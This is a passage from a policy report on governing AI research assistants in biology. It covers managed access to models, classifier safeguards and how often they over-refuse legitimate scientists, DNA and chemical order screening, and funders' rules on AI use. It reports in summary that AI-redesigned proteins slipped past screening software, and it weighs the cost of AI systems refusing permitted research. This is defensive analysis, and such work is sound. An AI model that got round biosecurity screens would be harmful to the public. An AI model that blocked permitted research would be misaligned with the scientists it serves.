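|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The developer, sometimes with the government | The applicant's identity, employer and purpose with the conditions for access | No access, or access only to a more restricted model | Developers have announced how to apply, but not how to appeal |
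| Research goal | The developer's software | The request with descriptions of forbidden or restricted work | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model | Feedback to the developer |
| Output | The developer's software | The draft answer with similar descriptions | The software withholds it or hands over to a weaker model | Feedback, if the user knows that something is missing |
| Order | The supplier, using screening software | The DNA sequence or chemical with a list, and the customer with identity records | Questions, then delivery, refusal or a report to the authorities | The customer can send more evidence |

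Approval at one checkpoint does little to secure approval at the next. A DNA supplier can refuse an order even if an AI company has vetted the customer, so the biochemist may have to explain her project more than once.

### Who gets access

Individual scientists can register their interest in Co-Scientist through a tool called Hypothesis Generation. Google DeepMind has also given an early business version to companies such as Bayer Crop Science and to US national laboratories. The announcement does not explain what Google DeepMind checks about applicants.

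Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Limiting a capability to vetted users on stated conditions is called managed access. Applicants in biology go through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

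One condition, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is that Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Scientists with unpublished results may dislike this, especially after the dispute over what Mario Rodríguez Mestre had shared with Claude. Anthropic is introducing an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer.

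The biology programme opened slowly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, enrolled the first scientists by late August, and announced an expanded programme in November. Export controls also made Mythos 5 unavailable until the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos was still limited to US organisations when the next version came out in September, though the company was working with the government to admit foreign ones. A laboratory in India, which has more snakebite deaths than any other country, could not have used Mythos then, even with a good safety record.

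Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August. Laboratory heads at universities and non-profit institutes could qualify by verifying their position, but the biologists and chemists among them still got only the company's less capable Opus-class models. The biochemist could therefore have passed this identity check and still needed to pass another for her antivenom work.

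OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to US business customers that passed a review. The review covered their research purpose, safety oversight and control over who could use the model. OpenAI's general models remain open to ordinary users, and the company automatically monitors biological requests.

Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do. It works best alongside monitoring, which lets a company withdraw access from a vetted user who behaves suspiciously. Vetting also favours people at large institutions, which have safety committees and staff to fill in forms, over equally careful scientists at small companies or in poorer countries.

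### Reviewing the research goal

Google has published one result on how Co-Scientist handles dangerous requests. *Towards an AI co-scientist*, a 2025 preprint by Gottweis and colleagues, describes a system in which software assessed every research goal for safety and rejected those it judged unsafe. The team tested the system with 1,200 adversarial goals (ones it should refuse) on 40 topics, and it passed every test.

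The team chose those goals and could include only dangers it had thought of, so they were not a random sample of dangerous requests. If they had been, the true failure rate would probably be below about 0.25%. The test also doesn't measure how the system treats legitimate scientists, since software that refused every request would also have scored perfectly. The team did not publish the goals, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were.

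Google DeepMind reports further tests of the version of Co-Scientist that scientists use now, including extensive internal and external safety evaluations and independent tests of whether people could misuse it in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. The company used the findings to build custom classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to flag unethical research goals and reduce unsafe output. The announcement gives no figures and doesn't name the independent testers. It also omits how many harmless goals the classifiers stop, whether a person reviews flags and whether scientists can appeal. By contrast, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has published a report under its own name on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Tests of Gemini alone could not supply the missing information about Co-Scientist, because a model's safeguards may not carry over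 to an agent built on it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) argues for "strategic ambiguity" in DNA screening, so that someone with bad intentions can't easily find a supplier that would let an order through. The same argument justifies keeping Google's test questions private. It is a much weaker reason to withhold overall error rates, which would help a university decide whether to rely on the screen but would be of little use to an attacker.

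According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), small AI classifiers check whether a user is asking for restricted biology or Fable is producing something harmful. The classifiers learn from written rules, which the company calls a constitution. In the summer, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifiers on new examples. When a classifier flags a request, the software sends it to an Opus model with less knowledge of biology.

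The antivenom project would almost certainly trigger this switch. In August the restricted subjects included virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the biochemist's request involves two of the three. She would get an answer from Opus and could send feedback. Her university would have to apply for Mythos before she could get an answer from the stronger model.

### Reviewing the output

Developers also check what their systems produce, because a harmless goal can lead to a hazardous idea. The 2025 preprint describes a system that reviewed the safety of each hypothesis even if the goal had passed. If the software judged a hypothesis unsafe, it removed that hypothesis from the tournament and did not show it to the scientist. The meta-review agent also monitored the overall direction of the research and could warn the user if it looked unsafe.

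Hiding an unsafe hypothesis keeps the information from spreading, but it can mislead a legitimate user. A biochemist might receive a ranked list of antivenom designs without knowing that the software had removed the best one. She couldn't object to its removal, and she might wrongly conclude that nobody had thought of that approach. If the system disclosed that it had withheld something, without giving details, she would at least know that the list was incomplete.

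OpenAI described a two-stage screening method in 2025. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and determines whether to block it. OpenAI can also ban the user's account, and in extreme cases it may inform the police.

OpenAI has also measured how often such a monitor misses unsafe conversations, and published the result. In April 2025 it tested an earlier version on 309 conversations that expert testers had marked as unsafe after about a thousand hours of work. The monitor would have blocked all but four, or 98.7%. That is a good result, though it is more than a year old. Because the test used only conversations already known to be unsafe, it doesn't show how many harmless ones the monitor would also have blocked.

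### False positives and the cost of caution

A screen gives a false positive when it flags something it should have let through, and a false negative when it lets through something it should have flagged. Making a screen stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, while a better screen can reduce both.

Because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate screen mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 10 of a million biology requests are malicious, and a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 legitimate requests, so more than 99.9% of its flags would be mistakes. Screening could still be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to an epidemic. But a flag alone is very weak evidence against a scientist, and developers should treat it that way.

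Anthropic accepted many false positives at first by launching Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked. It argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and subjects, so it is a poor measure of how often biologists were blocked. If biology made up 2% of sessions and the safeguards stopped every one, the average would be only 2%, even though no biologist could have used the model for work.

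Scientists complained quickly. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who mocked the model's likely reply to medical researchers: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Researchers were also angry that Anthropic planned to send some requests to the weaker model without telling the user. After the criticism, the company dropped that plan and agreed to show an alert. The change was important because a laboratory can't keep an accurate provenance record or compare two runs fairly without knowing which model produced them.

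By August, according to Anthropic, the new classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable would now usually answer a question about a blood test, but not the biochemist's questions, because her work is still in a restricted category.

Anthropic's false-positive rate doesn't measure the full burden on legitimate research, because the company counts a false positive only when the classifier flags a subject outside the restricted categories. By this definition, blocking a harmless person's question about antivenom design is a correct decision. A funder that wants to measure this burden should ask what share of verified scientists' requests the screen blocks and how long those scientists wait for access.

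How much a scientist loses also depends on how good the weaker model is. Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5, with Opus's safeguards off, on a 24-hour test of designing proteins that bind a target. That test is close to the antivenom task, so the biochemist would lose little if Opus's own safeguards didn't interfere. The loss could be much larger in other work, since Mythos scored 75.3% and Opus 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a broader test of research tasks. Fable scored 74.6% on that test with its safeguards on, almost as high as Mythos, because the safeguards block only a small part of science.

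### How a supplier checks a DNA order

After choosing a design, the biochemist needs a gene that cells can use to make the protein. She would usually order it from a company that builds DNA from a typed sequence of its four letters, called nucleotides. She might also order the gene for a harmless piece of the toxin, to test whether her protein sticks to that piece.

The supplier's software compares each order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Until recently, US guidance recommended checking each order in overlapping sections of 200 nucleotides, with a change to 50 due in October 2026. Harmless and dangerous organisms share many genes, so a match doesn't always indicate a threat. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's account of that guidance, suppliers could exempt sequences that match but pose no known risk.

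The biochemist's designed protein probably resembles nothing on the list, so the software would clear its gene. The piece of toxin might produce a match, in which case an employee would check who the biochemist is, whether her university exists and employs her, and whether the order makes sense for her research. A letter from the university's biosafety officer might resolve any doubts in a day or two. If the supplier was still worried, it could refuse the order and report it.

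ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department's office for emergency preparedness, recommends that customers as well as suppliers verify anyone they pass a sequence of concern to, and that all parties keep records of the transfer. If the biochemist gave some of the toxin gene to another laboratory, she would be expected to check the recipient.

US screening began as a voluntary practice. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) would have made federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that followed it, but the executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main changes:

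- Scientists with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers itself, whereas suppliers previously vouched for their own screening.
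- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- Violations can cost a scientist up to five years of federal funding and can count against the whole institution.

The companies that run the screening software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST has yet to standardise how and when they do so. If every match leads to a report, an antivenom laboratory could be reported to the FBI repeatedly just for doing its normal work. The rules should therefore distinguish between an order that produced a match and one that the supplier still found suspicious after asking questions.

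*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays *Science*'s interviews with scientists, who were cautiously positive. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised some of its key terms as vague and expected a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers, who would have to write the biochemist's letter.

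### The limits of matching known sequences

DNA screening is good at recognising sequences already on a list but less reliable for new designs, because proteins with different sequences can do the same job. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations reported in *Science* that existing screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins. They had warned the software's developers before publishing, and after several developers updated their products, the tools caught on average about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been harmful.

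If the software clears an order, this therefore means only that the order doesn't resemble a known hazard. That is the right result for the biochemist's antivenom, but it gives the supplier little information about a sequence with no natural relatives. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that engineered biology is increasingly hard to oversee with lists of sequences and organisms, and would give more weight to a system's properties, intended use and setting. That would suit new designs better, but a supplier can't ask an expert to assess the purpose of every order. The practical compromise is to let software clear most orders and have experts review the unusual ones.

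NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated protein sequences and structures without making the proteins work less well. A supplier that found the watermark would know that a participating AI tool had designed the protein, but not whether the protein was dangerous. Many proteins will have no watermark because people or other software designed them.

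Supporters of screening don't think it is enough on its own. Monrad and colleagues, whose non-profit, Sentinel Bio, has campaigned for it, write that technical advances have forced changes to their strategy and that they might later give screening a lower priority. They are also looking at contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, in interviews that 王 relays, calls DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one part of prevention, alongside plans for detecting and responding to outbreaks.

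### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

The November policy covers only federally funded work, and because it is an executive policy, a later president could change it without Congress. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would put screening into law for the whole US market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. It would direct the Department of Commerce to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

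Neither the bill nor a House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI seems to expect them to lapse, because it calls for Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the next session. It wants the combined law to cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, and to give Commerce one year to issue the rules.

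A screening law has an economic argument behind it as well as a security one. A supplier that screens carefully has to pay staff to do it and sometimes turns away customers, so a less careful rival can charge less. Major US suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, which would impose the same costs on their competitors. Their support is evidence that the rules are workable, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules to suit itself. For example, large suppliers could favour a certification process that small ones can't afford.

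Hopkins suggests that a US law may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt US standards, even without a treaty, so that they can keep selling to American customers. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. The UK's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary, while the European Commission proposed binding rules in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025.

### Chemical orders

The biochemist's chemical orders would attract little attention. She needs salts, growth medium and materials for purifying proteins, and the supplier would mainly check that she has an account through a real institution. Most large suppliers of laboratory chemicals won't deliver to a private address.

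Stricter checks apply to listed chemicals. US companies that handle the main ingredients of illegal drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. In the European Union, sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must check that business customers have a plausible professional need and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. National laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention and export controls also require licences and declarations.

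Under these rules, as in DNA screening, a supplier compares an order with a list and a customer with a stated purpose. But each list serves a different law, and no US rule requires a chemical supplier to run every order through certified software. The biggest difference is in custom synthesis, where a company makes a molecule to the customer's design. An AI co-scientist is most likely to need this service, because it may propose molecules that nobody sells. The company's chemists will usually look at the structure to plan a safe synthesis, and they may well notice a hazard. How closely they check the customer's purpose depends largely on the company.

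The DNA screening system would be hard to apply directly to chemicals. Two molecules can have almost the same structure but differ greatly in how poisonous they are, so resemblance to a listed chemical is a poor guide to toxicity. Many useful medicines are also toxic at high doses, and software that flagged every potentially toxic molecule would stop a large part of drug discovery. Chemical oversight therefore relies more on quantities, licences and suppliers' knowledge of their customers.

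### Managed access and open release

In an open release, the opposite of managed access, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. A laboratory can then run the model on its own computers, keep its ideas private, and repeat an analysis years later with the same software. Nobody else can turn the model off or restrict subjects such as virology. The period when Mythos 5 was unavailable shows how much this independence could matter to a laboratory that had built a project around that model.

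Open release also makes mistakes permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can tighten the classifier or suspend a user the same day. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the company can't recall it or see what they ask it. Leaving dangerous data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did, offers only partial protection.

The choice depends mainly on how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do. Anthropic believes that Fable 5, without safeguards, could provide abilities that such a person "could not find anywhere else". Outsiders can't fully check this assessment. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models, but it also loses biology customers by restricting them, so it has a reason not to exaggerate the danger. If a freely available model could do the same things, restricting Fable 5 would protect very little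 and still hold up scientists. Developers should therefore review each restriction as open models improve.

Managed access can also apply to information. The Microsoft study of DNA screening published its main findings, but its sensitive data and code went to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which shares them with applicants it approves. This lets other scientists check the work without making the details public. Unlike most AI companies' programmes, it also separates the researchers from the people who decide who may see the sensitive material.

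For the few models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, managed access is the better choice, because a company can quickly correct a wrongful refusal but cannot undo a harmful release. Managed access is fair only if the company publishes its criteria, answers within a fixed time, lets someone other than the original reviewer hear appeals, and admits foreign laboratories. The staff and safety records of foreign laboratories can be harder to confirm, but excluding them would keep the best tools for designing antivenoms away from many of the places that most need them.

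## What funders and universities require

Funders and universities can set conditions on how a biologist uses an AI co-scientist, even if she already has access to it and her orders pass every screen, because she needs a grant and an employer. Their rules can cover four activities: writing a grant application, reviewing one, doing the research and choosing its direction. A co-scientist matters most to the last of these, because it proposes what to study. But most funders wrote their AI policies after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and were thinking of written text. They regulate applications and reviews in detail, laboratory work more loosely, and the decision to pursue an AI's idea hardly at all.

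### Writing an application

NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has some of the strictest rules. For applications due from 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) accepts at most six a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It also does not treat an application as the applicants' original ideas if AI "substantially developed" all or any section of it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) adds that the agency will not consider such applications, though scientists may use AI in limited ways to reduce paperwork. NIH acted after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round.

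The limit of six is easy to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications. It doesn't cover training and conference grants, and it affects few people, since just 1.3% of applicants sent more than six in 2024. It restrains a few prolific applicants more than it controls the total number of applications. If AI helped every scientist who now sends one application a year to send two, their applications would double without anyone reaching the limit.

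The rule on applications substantially developed by AI is harder to enforce because NIH doesn't define "substantially" and relies partly on software that detects AI-written text. If NIH finds AI use after making an award, it can disallow costs, suspend or end the grant, withhold future awards and refer the case for a possible misconduct finding. However, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) advises institutions to look for evidence beyond AI detectors when deciding whether someone committed misconduct. A detector result can prompt NIH to examine an application, but an institution would also want drafts, chat logs or the applicant's own account.

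The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science outside medicine, requires less. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages applicants to describe how they used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) but doesn't require it. NSF wanted to learn how scientists use these tools before adding paperwork. NSF's *Policy Notice* (2025), which applies to awards made from 8 December 2025, states that misconduct can occur through AI tools but adds no disclosure requirement. The rules may change soon. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes a July draft that would rename and reorganise NSF's whole guide to grants.

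In October, NIH announced in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that federal agencies are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, under an executive order. NIH has kept the existing legal definition of AI, so only the name has changed, but anyone searching for newer US rules will also need to use the new term.

British funders permit more uses of AI but want applicants to tell them about some of these uses. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, launched its policy in September 2024, according to Wired-Gov's *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment* (2024). UKRI's *Generative artificial intelligence in application and assessment policy* covers all of its funding opportunities. In the text in force in July 2026, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and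 assessment*, UKRI expects applicants to be open about substantive use, such as developing hypotheses or analysing data. They needn't mention translation or help with English, but they may not let AI generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement".

Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research, divides uses in the same way in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, but it requires disclosure of substantive use. Both organisations signed the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, as did five others, including the Royal Society and Cancer Research UK. The group published the statement in September 2023 and revised it in June 2026 to add examples of acceptable and unacceptable use.

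The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists across Europe, treats AI like any other outside help. Its governing Scientific Council accepts that applicants use AI to brainstorm, search the literature and revise text, and holds them fully responsible for what they submit. The December 2023 guidelines from China's Ministry of Science and Technology are stricter. Scientists may not use generative AI to produce application materials directly or cite AI-generated references they haven't verified. They must also label important AI-generated content and explain how they produced it.

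Evidence on whether disclosure is enough comes from outside biology. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open internet technology, used to accept moderate use of AI if applicants documented it. NLnet (2026) reversed this policy in October after what its director of strategy, Michiel Leenaars, called "an avalanche of additional proposals lacking maturity and relevance". Applicants may no longer use generative AI to write proposals, except for accessibility needs, and may use it only in a "read-only" way while developing a project. NLnet gives no figures, and Leenaars limits the conclusion to NLnet's field. Still, its experience suggests that disclosure rules do little to limit weak applications, because disclosing AI use takes much less time than writing a good proposal.

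The main policies differ most in how firmly they require disclosure and in what happens to people who break them:

| Policy | Date | Whom it covers | What applicants must disclose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | July 2025, with further advice in May 2026 | Applicants and grant holders; separate rules bind reviewers | The May advice recommends describing any use of AI | Rejection; after an award, loss of current or future funding |
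| NSF | December 2023; misconduct definition changed December 2025 | Applicants, grant holders and reviewers | Nothing, though NSF encourages disclosure | Misconduct proceedings; action against reviewers who breach confidentiality |
| UKRI | Launched September 2024 | Applicants and assessors | Substantive use, as an expectation | Rejection, bans of any length, an end to funding, or repayment of unspent money |
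| Wellcome | Current text undated | Applicants, reviewers and host organisations | Substantive use, as a requirement | Investigation; the policy lists no specific penalties |
| Research Funders Policy Group | September 2023, revised June 2026 | Seven signatories, which set their own detailed rules | AI output, as best practice | Left to each funder |
| ERC position | 2023 | ERC applicants | Outside help, under ordinary rules on acknowledgement | The ERC's general misconduct procedures |
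| European Commission guidelines | Fourth version, October 2026 | Nobody, because they are non-binding | Substantial use, as a recommendation | None |
| China's science ministry | December 2023 | Scientists and research institutions, as guidance | Important AI-generated content | General misconduct rules, which allow funding bans |

### When the hypothesis came from an AI

These differences matter to, for example, a biologist who asks Co-Scientist for new targets in liver fibrosis, chooses one, checks the literature and writes every sentence of her application herself. Wellcome would allow this if she declared it, because its list of substantive uses includes help with "idea generation or development of hypotheses". UKRI would also allow it and would expect her to be open about it.

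NIH's position is less clear. In advice issued jointly with ORI, NIH (2026) says it understands an application to be the original idea of the institution and its research team. Read literally, that could exclude a hypothesis that software proposed, even if a person wrote the text. On a narrower reading, NIH objects only to AI-written applications. Its examples of possible misconduct support the narrower reading, since they include generating a whole application with AI agents and copying text without disclosure, but not getting an idea from an agent. The published rules don't settle the question. The biologist would clearly take a risk by pasting in the NIH-style application page that Co-Scientist can write for her.

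The same NIH advice asks scientists to describe how they used AI while developing an application. An applicant who discloses AI use could therefore give NIH grounds to reject the proposal, while one who does not disclose it might be funded. UKRI and Wellcome avoid this problem by keeping disclosures out of the assessment. UKRI also forbids assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI, which protects people who write in an unusual style or in a second language.

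The British approach has assessors ignore the AI's part in an application, so they can't ask whether anyone checked the sources behind an AI-generated hypothesis. Funders could avoid this problem by asking every applicant how they checked the evidence for their central idea, wherever it came from. Assessors could then judge the checking without penalising anyone for using AI.

### Reviewing applications

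Funders are stricter with reviewers than with applicants, mainly to protect confidentiality. Applications contain unpublished ideas, and a reviewer who pastes one into a public chatbot may disclose those ideas to the company that runs it. NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. NSF bars them from uploading any part of a proposal to tools it has not approved, and treats a breach as a violation of their confidentiality pledge. UKRI allows assessors to use AI to polish the language of a review, as long as they enter no part of the application and don't ask the AI to summarise or evaluate it.

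Wellcome permits more than this, letting reviewers use AI for side tasks, such as checking whether someone has already done the research, if they don't enter the application itself. An AI search may find earlier work that a reviewer has missed. But the boundary is hard to draw, because a reviewer who types a precise description of a new idea into a search agent has revealed much of the idea without uploading any of the application.

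Confidentiality is only one reason for these rules, since funders can buy AI tools that keep data private. Wellcome's staff use such tools to check whether applications are eligible, but not to assess their quality or help decide what to fund. Reviewers must also form their own judgement, and UKRI says it values assessors' "unique perspectives". If every member of a panel consulted the same model, the panel could lose much of the benefit of having several members.

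From October 2026, UKRI will make eight changes to its assessment process, partly in response to AI. It will interview applicants for higher-risk awards, and its rules already forbid applicants to use generative AI in interviews. It will trial letting staff reject weak applications before expert review. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to the same competition assess one another's proposals. This method suits rising demand because each new application adds a reviewer. UKRI aims to cut the time it takes to process grants by at least half by 2031.

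Another measure is a trial of AI assessment on past applications, which will compare the AI's conclusions with UKRI's actual decisions. Because UKRI has already made these decisions, the trial can't harm any applicant. But the results will be hard to interpret. If the AI agrees with the panels, it may simply have learned their preferences, and if it disagrees, either could be right. Comparing both with the outcomes of funded projects would be more informative, but UKRI would have no outcomes for the applications it rejected.

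### Doing the research

Fewer policies cover the research itself, and those that do mostly address honesty in reporting it. In its May 2026 advice, NIH warns that scientists could commit fabrication or falsification by generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, or by altering images with AI without fully disclosing it. NIH asks scientists to describe how they used AI in the research and data analysis in enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

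ORI followed with formal guidance in August. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises that guidance for the university's scientists, notes that disclosure helps a scientist but doesn't guarantee protection, because the disclosed use may depart from accepted practice. It also warns about tools that alter data automatically, such as smartphone cameras that enhance photographs. If a generative AI tool has changed research data, the scientist has to prove that the change was an honest error. That is hard for anyone using an agent that cleans data over hundreds of steps, unless the agent logs every change.

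In May, NIH and ORI warned that presenting AI-generated references as real could be data fabrication. But according to the University of Arizona's summary of the August guidance, an invented reference may not count as fabricated data unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. The August version fits the misconduct regulation better, because a reference in a paper's introduction is not a research result. A funder or journal can still punish the scientist under its own rules.

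Even advisory recommendations like these can have legal force, because they help define the accepted practices against which institutions judge misconduct. A scientist who ignored NIH's advice to disclose AI use in her analysis wouldn't automatically be guilty of misconduct, but an institution could use that advice to show what her colleagues expected.

None of these policies limits how many steps an agent may take before a person checks its work. A 12-hour run by a co-scientist and a single question to a chatbot fall under the same general duties to check and disclose. The European Commission has begun to address this difference in the fourth version of its *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026), which describes agentic AI as able to tackle complex tasks "with some degree of planning and autonomy". But the Commission presents its recommendations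 as a translation of existing principles, not as new requirements. It calls this update, published in October, the most extensive so far. The update came five months after the third version, so an institution that copies the guidelines into its own rules will need to revise those rules often.

### Choosing the direction

Funders mention AI's role in choosing a research direction, but almost always as something to disclose. UKRI, Wellcome and the joint statement list hypothesis development among the uses of AI in an application. In its May 2026 guidelines, the European Commission also included identifying research gaps, formulating research aims and developing hypotheses among the uses that could have a substantial impact. NIH's originality rule comes closest to a restriction. None of the policies in the table requires a named person to approve a research goal before a system starts work,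 or to explain why the laboratory chose one AI proposal over the others.

This may not be a serious omission. Scientists have always taken ideas from colleagues, chance remarks and other people's papers, and funders have rarely asked where an idea came from. They judge whether it is worth testing, and a good hypothesis is no worse because software suggested it. When a grant panel compares two liver projects, people are already deciding which direction the research takes.

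That argument works for the hypothesis in the application but less well for what happens after the award, when a co-scientist can propose a new direction every week. Some older NIH rules help here, although they were written without AI in mind. Grant holders need NIH's approval before they change the scope of a project, and signs of such a change include new specific aims, a shift from one disease to another and a switch to a different animal model. If an agent recommended moving a leukaemia project to lymphoma, the laboratory would probably have to ask NIH first, but it would not need to ask before following a recommendation to try another leukaemia drug that fitted the original aims.

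Rules about single projects can't deal with the combined effect of many laboratories asking similar systems what to study. Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million papers in a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but their work collectively covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. The study was observational, and most of the AI-assisted papers in it used older forms of AI that analyse data instead of proposing ideas, so it doesn't measure the effect of co-scientists. Funders are well placed to check whether co-scientists narrow research because they see thousands of applications. Wellcome, which already collects declarations of AI use for monitoring, could publish aggregate figures on how often applicants got their hypotheses from AI and whether those hypotheses were more alike than others.

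### Funders that pay for AI-led research

Funders that pay specifically for AI to take a larger part in research have the best opportunity to set conditions. The largest such programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the US Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the government's scientific data and supercomputers with AI agents and robotic laboratories. The agents are meant to explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows.

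Most of the conditions in the order concern security and ownership. The department must protect classified information, check its supply chain, meet federal cybersecurity standards, and vet and authorise outside users. It must also set policies on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments, and report each year on the platform's results. The order doesn't require a person to approve an agent's experiments or a laboratory to keep a record of the agent's decisions. The national laboratories' existing safety rules still apply, and the department can add conditions to individual grants. According to *AI Usage in Proposals*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, the department has no general policy that bans generative AI in grant proposals or requires applicants to disclose its use.

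The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky, ambitious projects, runs a much smaller programme. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that ARIA had chosen 12 "AI Scientist" projects from 245 proposals and was giving each about £500,000 for nine months. ARIA defined an AI scientist as a system that can carry out a whole scientific workflow, from forming a hypothesis to running the experiment and analysing the results. Each team was supposed to show by the end that its system had produced new findings.

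ARIA doesn't appear to have published any conditions on human approval, logging or dual-use review specific to these projects. Its contracts may contain some, and British safety law still covers the laboratories. But the projects are short and have to show new findings, which puts pressure on teams to test whatever looks promising. ARIA could learn as much from the failures if it required every team to publish the proposals its system made, which ones people rejected and why. That would also help fill the gap in evidence about how often unfiltered proposals work.

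In February, the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced a partnership with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that funds and employs biomedical scientists. The two would develop specialised AI agents for laboratories, with the work based at HHMI's Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. The agents would combine experimental knowledge with scientific instruments and analysis software, and scientists would use Claude "to plan and execute experiments". Anthropic also announced a partnership with the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, to develop groups of agents that analyse data and design experiments.

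Anthropic's announcement contains two good aims. Scientific AI should provide reasoning that researchers can evaluate and trace, and the Allen Institute's agents should leave researchers in control of scientific direction. The second aim is unusual in addressing direction explicitly. But the announcement sets no conditions on who must approve an experiment, how long logs must be kept or what happens if an agent exceeds its instructions. HHMI could set these conditions itself. As an employer, it has more control over its scientists' daily work than most funders have. For example, it could refuse to connect an agent to an instrument until the laboratory had named someone to supervise it.

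| Programme | Published oversight conditions | No published condition identified |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Data security, user vetting, policies on ownership, annual reports | Human approval of experiments; records of agents' decisions |
| ARIA's AI Scientist projects | A nine-month limit and a demonstration of new findings | AI-specific approval, logging or dual-use review |
| HHMI and Anthropic | General aims of traceable reasoning and support for human judgement | Approval, logging or screening |

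### University policies

Under US misconduct rules, the Office of Research Integrity doesn't require universities to write AI policies, though it notes that such policies can help committees decide misconduct cases. Many universities have written general guidance on generative AI, but rules made specifically for research agents are rare.

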